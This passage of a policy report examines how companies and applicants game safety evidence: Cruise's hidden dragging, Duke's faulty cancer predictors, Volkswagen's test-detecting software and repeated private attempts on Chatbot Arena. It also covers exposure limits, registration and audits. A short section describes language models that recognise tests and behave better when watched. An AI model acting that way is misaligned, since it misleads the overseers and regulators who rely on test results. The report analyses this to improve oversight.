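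More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the video but didn't explain that the car had moved again. They later said they had meant the video to show this without explanation. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and the California DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

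Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, filed one day and ten days after the crash. Several authorities penalised the company.

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withheld information about the crash and misled the commission | $112,500 |
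| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of required crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | Submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

A law firm that Cruise hired found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise's leaders or staff had set out to mislead regulators in the meetings. However, Cruise admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false written report to influence the investigation.

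The company could do this because it held the video and wrote its own account of the crash. Officials could check that account against other evidence only if they knew what to look for. The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, which was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the project. Losing permission to operate in California was a far more serious penalty.

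Applicants can omit evidence without meaning to deceive. The drug companies whose brochures described almost only positive animal studies may have followed a common practice without breaking any rule. But a reviewer who sees only the favourable evidence will be too optimistic either way.

### Duke University's cancer predictors

In 2006, researchers led by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins at Duke University published what looked like an important advance in cancer treatment. For each drug, they had compared gene activity in cancer cells that responded to it with gene activity in cells that didn't, and used the differences to build a predictor. In principle, a doctor could then test a patient's tumour and choose the drug most likely to work. From 2007, Duke used the predictors in three trials to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer.

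Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results because colleagues wanted to use the method. The Duke group hadn't published enough detail to repeat the analysis, so the two men worked backwards from the data and the reported results. It took well over a thousand hours. They found several basic errors:

- Some gene lists were shifted by one row, so that the paper named the gene next to the correct one.
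- For some drugs, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were reversed.
- Some samples appeared more than once, occasionally with contradictory labels.
- Some of the genes that supposedly made a predictor work couldn't have come from the stated analysis.

The reversed labels were the most alarming because a predictor that confuses sensitive and resistant tumours will tend to recommend the drug that is less likely to help. The trial could then be worse for patients than choosing between the drugs at random.

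Baggerly and Coombes published their first criticism in 2007. The Duke researchers replied that they had corrected some clerical errors and that the method still worked. In 2009, the two statisticians published a longer analysis in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, warning that patients might be at risk. Duke suspended the trials that October and asked two outside statisticians to review the predictors.

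The review failed because the reviewers worked from data that the Duke researchers had prepared. In November, Baggerly sent Duke a new analysis showing that at least 43 of 59 samples in a recently posted data set were mislabeled. After Nevins objected, Duke's officials didn't pass the analysis to the reviewers. The reviewers concluded that the approach was viable, and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

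The trials continued until July, when *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. More than 30 biostatisticians also wrote to the head of the National Cancer Institute asking for the trials to stop. Duke suspended them again and later ended them. By then, more than 100 patients had enrolled. The discovery of Potti's false claim did more to stop the trials than three years of detailed statistical criticism, probably because administrators could check his CV in an afternoon.

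Some of the errors may have been honest, since it is easy to shift a column in a spreadsheet. But the federal Office of Research Integrity found in 2015 that Potti had also falsified data. In one grant application, Potti wrote that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 patients had enrolled and none had responded. Potti accepted restrictions on future research without admitting or denying the findings.

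Duke's ethics board could approve the trials without an independent test of the predictors, and a paper in a leading journal made them look well supported. In 2012, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, proposed a stricter sequence. Researchers should first fix every step of the calculation, so that nobody can adjust the predictor later. They should then confirm that it works on samples they didn't use to develop it, preferably with someone else holding the patients' results. A trial should use it to choose treatment only after that. The committee also wanted researchers to make their data and computer code available for others to check.

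Independent samples would have been particularly useful at Duke. A predictor with reversed or scrambled labels can appear accurate when its developers test it on data with the same mistakes, but it should fail when someone else supplies the samples and keeps the answers secret.

### Easy miles and hurried tests

California doesn't say how to divide a car's 50,000 test miles among the parts of its operational design domain, so a company can meet the requirement with true data and still learn little about some of them. Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on motorways, in suburbs and in a city centre, and drives 48,000 miles on motorways and 1,000 in each of the other two. It could argue that it has complied because it has tested in every part of the domain. If it has no crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the crash rate of about one per 16,700 miles overall, but about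 one per 330 miles for the city centre alone.

Easy miles are also much quicker to collect. Ten cars driving eight hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in about 10 days on motorways at 60 mph, but would need about 52 days in heavy traffic at 12 mph. A company in a hurry therefore has good reason to spend as little time as possible on the streets where the car most needs testing.

The rules limit this tactic. A company gains little by leaving the city centre out of its application, because its permit won't then cover the city centre. The department can also request any additional information it considers necessary, such as the number of miles on each type of road, and can refuse an application if the driving was too one-sided, so an attentive official could compensate for the weakness in the wording. There is no documented case of a company padding its mileage under these rules, but the rules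 are still new.

Test hours can also put pressure on the people who run the tests. In April 2022, Bloomberg reported that Amazon's delivery drones had crashed five times in about four months at a test site in Oregon. One crash in June 2021 started a fire that burned more than 20 acres. A former employee who worked on the flights alleged that Amazon cared more about completing flights than about safety, sometimes gave crew members several tasks at once, and ran flights with too few people. Another former employee said Amazon dismissed him after he raised safety concerns.

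Amazon denied the allegations. It said its tests complied with all applicable regulations, nobody had been hurt, and the purpose of testing was to push its drones to their limits in a controlled area. The crashes are weak evidence for either side, because even a careful company testing a new aircraft over empty land should expect some. There is no official finding that Amazon rushed its tests to meet a regulatory requirement.

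If true, the allegations would still matter, because a requirement for a large number of flights rewards speed, and a tired or overloaded crew may miss a minor fault that later causes a crash. The FAA's criteria for Amazon prevent the company from leaving bad flights out of its certification tests, but a complete list doesn't show whether the crew had enough time to inspect the drone between flights.

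There are few documented cases of applicants gaming drone waivers. One reason may be that waivers have no required mileage or pass mark. Applicants can still exaggerate their crew's training or omit a failed flight, but outsiders would rarely be able to tell. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that applicants have been honest.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests by using software that detected when a car was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing the software in about 482,000 diesel cars. The software used information such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

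These clues worked because the official test followed a published procedure. A laboratory puts the car on rollers and runs it through a fixed sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected this pattern, it kept the pollution controls fully working. On the road, it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

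Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover Volkswagen's fraud by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. California's air regulator then varied its own tests and pressed the company to explain the results. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017, it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

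More laboratory testing wouldn't have helped. If an authority had run the official procedure another thousand times, the cars would probably have passed almost every time. The rule of three can't be applied to those results, because Volkswagen had deliberately made the cars behave differently on the road.

A self-driving car has even more information it could use to recognise a test. It usually knows its exact position, so its software could drive more cautiously at a regulator's test track than on the road outside. No official finding shows that a self-driving company has done this. But a company could get a similar result without dishonest code, by adjusting its software until it passed the scenarios a regulator had published.

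### Choosing the best of many attempts

Developers of language models can also improve their results by having their models take a test many times. Users of Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts millions of these votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few large developers privately test many versions of a model before a release. They could then choose which version to put forward, and the other scores stayed private. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

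Choosing the highest-scoring version is partly legitimate, because it may really be better. But some of its lead will be luck, since the score depends on which users happen to vote and what they ask. If all 27 versions were equally good, and chance typically moved a score about 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10), the highest score would on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart.

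The organisation that runs the leaderboard disputed much of the paper. It said it had told the public about private testing, that any developer could submit models, and that testing several versions helps developers find out what users prefer. Votes cast after a release should also gradually correct a lucky score. These are fair points, and the developers weren't breaking the leaderboard's rules. The rules allowed the problem because they didn't limit the number of attempts or require developers to disclose them.

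Meta reached second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversation. The version people could download was later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, but the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their policy. Software updates to self-driving cars similarly mean that people get a different version from the one tested.

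Repeated attempts would weaken other thresholds as well. At Duke's hospitals, a saved instruction for Scout that fails a quarter of the time has a 24% chance of passing the five-patient check. If its author could submit five slightly different versions, all equally unreliable, the chance that at least one passed would be 74%. A reviewer who sees a passing result therefore needs to know how many earlier attempts failed. There is no evidence that Duke's staff have submitted multiple versions in this way.

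### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can now detect when someone is testing them, and some behave better when they do. A safety test may contain a suspiciously convenient temptation, a fictional company with very few files, or a question that resembles a published benchmark. A model trained on text that includes descriptions of such tests can pick up these clues, and may write in its reasoning that the situation is probably a test.

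Volkswagen's fraud relied on software that its staff wrote to detect emissions tests. A language model can produce a similar effect without any engineer planning it, because it can learn to detect tests as a by-product of training that improves its general understanding of situations. If training also rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well there and less well elsewhere.

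It is hard to tell how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a particular result, because a model might mention the test without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test. A developer can therefore report every test score honestly and still give a regulator too favourable an impression of the model. Tests built from records of real work, like those OpenAI uses before giving a model to its staff, contain fewer clues that they are tests, but a capable model may still notice that its actions have no effect outside the test.

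## How strict should the requirement be, and who should check it?

A strict evidence requirement keeps some dangerous systems away from the public, but it also delays good ones, and people may die or go without help in the meantime.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting. They compared selling self-driving cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They found that selling early saved more lives over 15 years in nearly every case they modelled, and over 30 years in every case, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

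The model covered 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them.

| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, or about 26,000 for each year of delay.

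This result depends on cars becoming safer mainly by driving more miles. In the first scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. If they could improve as quickly in simulators and small fleets, waiting would do far less harm. Kalra and Groves thought that implausible, but Waymo's cars already have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after driving less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo needed public roads to achieve this, so its record supports allowing trials more than selling everyone cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

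The result also depends on how quickly people buy the cars. As RAND explains, the model doesn't predict this or the rate of improvement, but works out how many people would die if the user's own assumptions were right. (RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the research.)

Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed everyone knew exactly how safe the cars were when they went on sale. This is the most important assumption for a trial, because a prototype might turn out to be 10% safer than a human driver or three times as dangerous. A company would need to drive well over 100 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars have even 10% fewer reported crashes than human drivers. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given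 level of safety.

A stricter requirement for starting a trial leads to more deaths only if it delays the services that follow. If one company spends six more months on a test track, there may be no additional deaths if a competitor is already ahead, but a rule that delayed the whole industry by six months could, at the same rate, lead to about 13,000 more deaths.

### People who haven't agreed to the risk

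In a road trial, pedestrians bear a risk now so that other people may be safer later. Engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen call this trade "ethically controversial" and, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), ask how much to discount future benefits that may never arrive. A supporter of early trials could argue that if the technology would save 26,000 lives a year, introducing it one day sooner would save about 70 people. But a trial has that benefit only if it speeds up the whole industry, and pedestrians face the risk whether or not it does.

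Medical research rules don't settle the question. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US rules set no specific limit on the risks a study can impose on people outside it and don't require their consent. If researchers deliberately infect a volunteer, for example, the volunteer's neighbours might catch the disease. Holly Fernandez Lynch has pointed out that these rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that participants and bystanders matter equally.

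Giving every bystander a participant's right to refuse would end road trials, so a limit on the risk to bystanders is more practical. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) also recommends that companies consult local communities before a trial and consider their answers when setting its times, places and maximum speeds. It calls for a new safety assessment when a trial effectively becomes a deployment, for instance because the company removes the safety driver, adds many vehicles or starts carrying customers.

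Early harm can also spread quickly. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake at once, which human drivers rarely do. A faulty update could cause many serious crashes before the company reversed it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that were stranded on a street because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the phone network.

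A bad trial can set back the technology too. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company settled with her for roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concluded that the right standard was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. But Cruise's failure didn't stop Waymo from expanding, so one company's bad trial doesn't necessarily hold back the others.

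### Is a human driver the right comparison?

The obvious standard for a self-driving car is that it be safer than an average human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving use human performance as their baseline.

Of Koopman's objections, the most relevant to a trial is that deaths are too rare for anyone to measure the result in time.

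The average is also hard to define. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. The national average includes drunk drivers and many old cars, so a new car with automatic emergency braking might beat it even if the car were more dangerous with its self-driving software in control than with a person driving.

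An average can also hide who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts the public would accept this, and thinks it would have good reason not to. Other problems don't appear in crash statistics, such as the 74 incidents involving robotaxis that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

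Supporters reply that critics focus on the strange things robotaxis do and ignore the ordinary human mistakes the cars avoid. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says Waymo's cars are 80% to 90% less likely than human drivers to put people in harm's way on a wide range of measures. Independent research also finds a large improvement, though it varies between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

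The choice of comparison can even reverse the result. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, disputes a report that put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was based on only three crashes, so one incident made up a third of the evidence, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 times the drivers' rate.

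Koopman still rejects the net statistical approach and says it will be years before anyone knows how the technology performs at scale. That is true for deaths and for companies that don't publish their mileage, but the evidence on ordinary crashes and injuries in the cities Waymo serves is already better than he suggests.

Koopman would replace the single average with several minimum standards. Cars should be no worse overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, shouldn't add substantially to the risk for any group, should obey road rules except with good reason, and should have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. A company couldn't offset a failure on one standard with a good result on another. But Koopman wouldn't require a car that met them all to be perfect, which brings him closer to Kalra and Groves than his criticism suggests.

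One of his proposed standards is more doubtful. He doesn't want self-driving cars to increase total transport risk by encouraging people to travel more. A reader replied that the extra trips also have value, and that society wouldn't accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways even though it would reduce crashes.

In a first trial, the standard should apply to the car and its safety driver together. The software can be much worse than a human driver if an attentive safety driver corrects it reliably enough that pedestrians face no more danger than they would from an ordinary car. Once the car runs without a safety driver, the software and any remote support have to meet the standard on their own. The main question at the start is therefore how good the supervision is. After Uber's fatal crash, the industry updated SAE J3018, its safety standard for test driving, but Koopman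 and Widen wrote in 2024 that no company then operating publicly said it followed J3018. Requiring companies to follow it would cost much less than requiring millions of miles of driving.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

| | Fixed threshold | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Applicants know the minimum in advance | Applicants must guess what will satisfy reviewers |
| Ways to game it | Easy miles, repeated attempts, software tuned to known tests | Selective evidence, persuasive writing, pressure on officials |
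| Regulator's workload | Low, unless officials check the underlying data | High, because each application needs expert reviewers |

Waymo prefers to use judgement in its own launch decisions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes experts weighing all the company's evidence instead of relying on a single factor, and delaying a launch if they find critical problems. This is good engineering practice, but a published threshold would at least give outsiders something to check.

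Several thresholds are harder to game than one, because miles driven in easy conditions don't help a company pass a test on a track. But each additional test makes it more likely that a good car will fail at least one by chance. If a good car has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Regulators should therefore allow retests, as long as the company discloses every attempt.

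Regulators can combine the advantages of thresholds and judgement by using a threshold to screen applications and judgement to decide which to approve, as California does. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make their judgement more predictable. They could also turn repeated decisions into general rules, as the FAA did with night flights by drones.

### Do minimum mileages favour established companies?

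A fixed mileage requirement costs a small company more per car. Suppose each test mile costs $4. California's 50,000-mile requirement would then cost $200,000, which is $200 per car for a company planning a fleet of 1,000 but $40,000 per car for one planning a fleet of five. The million miles required for heavy trucks across both test stages would cost $4 million. An established company may already have driven the miles for other reasons.

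California's minimums are too new to show whether they keep competitors out. Complaints from companies aren't good evidence that they do, since Tesla, which could easily afford the required driving, has complained too. Relying on a regulator's judgement can also favour large companies, because they can employ more lawyers and safety engineers to work on an application and can survive a long review. Some drone makers gave up because the FAA's approval process was so slow.

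A fairer requirement would depend on the size and danger of the trial. A newcomer that wants to run five shuttles at 15 mph would need less evidence than a company that wants to put 500 cars on city streets, and could collect more as it grew.

### Limiting exposure

An exposure limit makes the size of a trial depend on the evidence. The regulator sets a cap on average harm and keeps each stage small enough to satisfy:

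highest plausible failure rate × planned exposure × average harm per failure ≤ cap

In a hypothetical telephone service, an AI asks callers about their symptoms and tells them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. A failure is a call in which the AI tells someone who needs urgent care to wait. The regulator estimates that one in ten uncorrected failures would cause a serious injury, and it will accept an average of 0.3 serious injuries per stage.

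Before the trial, the company tests the AI on 3,000 recorded calls without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 in 1,000. In the first stage, a nurse listens to every call and can interrupt. If nurses miss no more than one failure in ten, each failure causes an average of 0.01 serious injuries, so the largest permitted stage is:

0.3 / (0.001 × 0.01) = 30,000 calls

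In the second stage, a nurse reviews each call within an hour and rings the caller back if necessary. Some callbacks will come too late, so the regulator counts three failures in ten as uncorrected. In the third stage, nurses review only a sample of calls afterwards, and the regulator counts every failure as uncorrected. The figures in the table apply if no failures occur, and those after the first stage are based only on live calls.

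| Stage | Failure-free calls beforehand | Highest plausible failure rate | Serious injuries per failure | Largest permitted stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nurse listens to every call | 3,000 (recorded) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 30,000 calls |
| 2. Nurse reviews every call within an hour | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 100,000 calls |
| 3. Nurses review a sample | 130,000 | About 1 in 43,000 | 0.1 | 130,000 calls |

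If the company skipped the second stage and went straight to sampling, its 30,000 clean calls would justify only another 30,000. It can therefore have more callers or less supervision, but it needs more evidence to have both.

Failures make the next stage smaller. If the AI failed twice in the first 30,000 calls, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 1 in 4,800, and the second stage would shrink to about 48,000 calls. The company has to count failures that nurses corrected, since the aim is to learn how the AI would perform without nurses. If the company then changes the AI to fix the problem, the earlier calls become weaker evidence about the new version.

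The calculation depends heavily on how well the nurses supervise. If they got bored and missed half the failures in the first stage, the average harm could be five times the cap. The company could check their supervision by having actors make calls in which the AI is set up to give bad advice.

The cap is also only an average. If the failure rate were as high as the evidence allows, each stage would have about a 26% chance of causing at least one serious injury. Someone has to defend that figure to the public, perhaps by comparing it with injuries from a service staffed entirely by nurses. A faulty update could misdirect every caller at once, so the regulator needs a daily limit and a quick way to switch the service off. The regulator also needs a limit for the whole industry, because ten companies that each stayed within the cap could together cause an average of three serious injuries per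 stage.

### Who should check the evidence

An exposure limit works only if the company counts its failures honestly. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks only some of them, after they go on sale. In Europe, independent organisations test vehicles before a government approves them, but Koopman and Widen note that these testers work under contract to the manufacturers. A tester that fails too many vehicles may lose customers.

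Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could similarly choose the testers for an AI trial and pay them from a fund to which all applicants contribute. The main drawbacks would be the fees and the wait for scarce experts.

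Registering a trial before it starts makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 57% of them found a benefit on their main measure. All 25 later trials had registered and named their main measure beforehand, and only 8% found a benefit on it. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without registration almost half might have looked successful.

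This was a comparison over time, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found little sign that tougher comparison treatments or less industry funding explained it. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results among registered studies, although they had larger samples. Registration probably helps most when someone compares the final report with the original plan.

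Registration also needs enforcement. Only about 59% of the trials in *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* were registered before they began. For AI, a regulator could refuse to count any unregistered trial as evidence. Registration requires little more than paperwork and the loss of some commercial secrecy, and the regulator could delay publication of sensitive details.

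Requiring companies to report all attempts, as the FAA does for drone certification flights, is meant to stop them from running ten test campaigns and submitting only the best one. But engineers may avoid difficult experiments if each failure goes on the company's record. Regulators can reduce this problem by letting companies experiment privately, as long as they declare in advance which tests they will use as evidence and report all of those.

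Random audits can catch companies that ignore these duties. If a company has falsified 5% of its vehicle logs, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false log, provided that the auditor can recognise it. The auditor must choose from a complete list, and might need to compare the logs with odometer readings to see whether any are missing. Checking 60 logs takes little work, but if only one log in 10,000 were falsified, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance of finding one.

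Auditors and researchers also need the underlying data. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Cruise, Zoox and the other companies didn't publish their mileage. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Goedicke and colleagues argue that companies should share the data they collect about the public on public roads. Publishing all of it could expose people's faces and movements as well as trade secrets, so giving approved researchers access is a better starting point. The California DMV already requires confidentiality from the outside experts who review safety cases.

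Penalties have to outweigh the benefit of cheating. If a company expects to gain $20 million by hiding a fault and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding it unprofitable. If audits raised the chance to one in two, a fine above $40 million would be enough. Cruise's official penalties were far smaller, and the risk of losing its permits didn't stop it from filing a false report.

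Revoking permission to test protects the public from a company that has lied, but it also takes the service away from people who rely on it. Revoking permission is easier early in a trial, before many people rely on the service.
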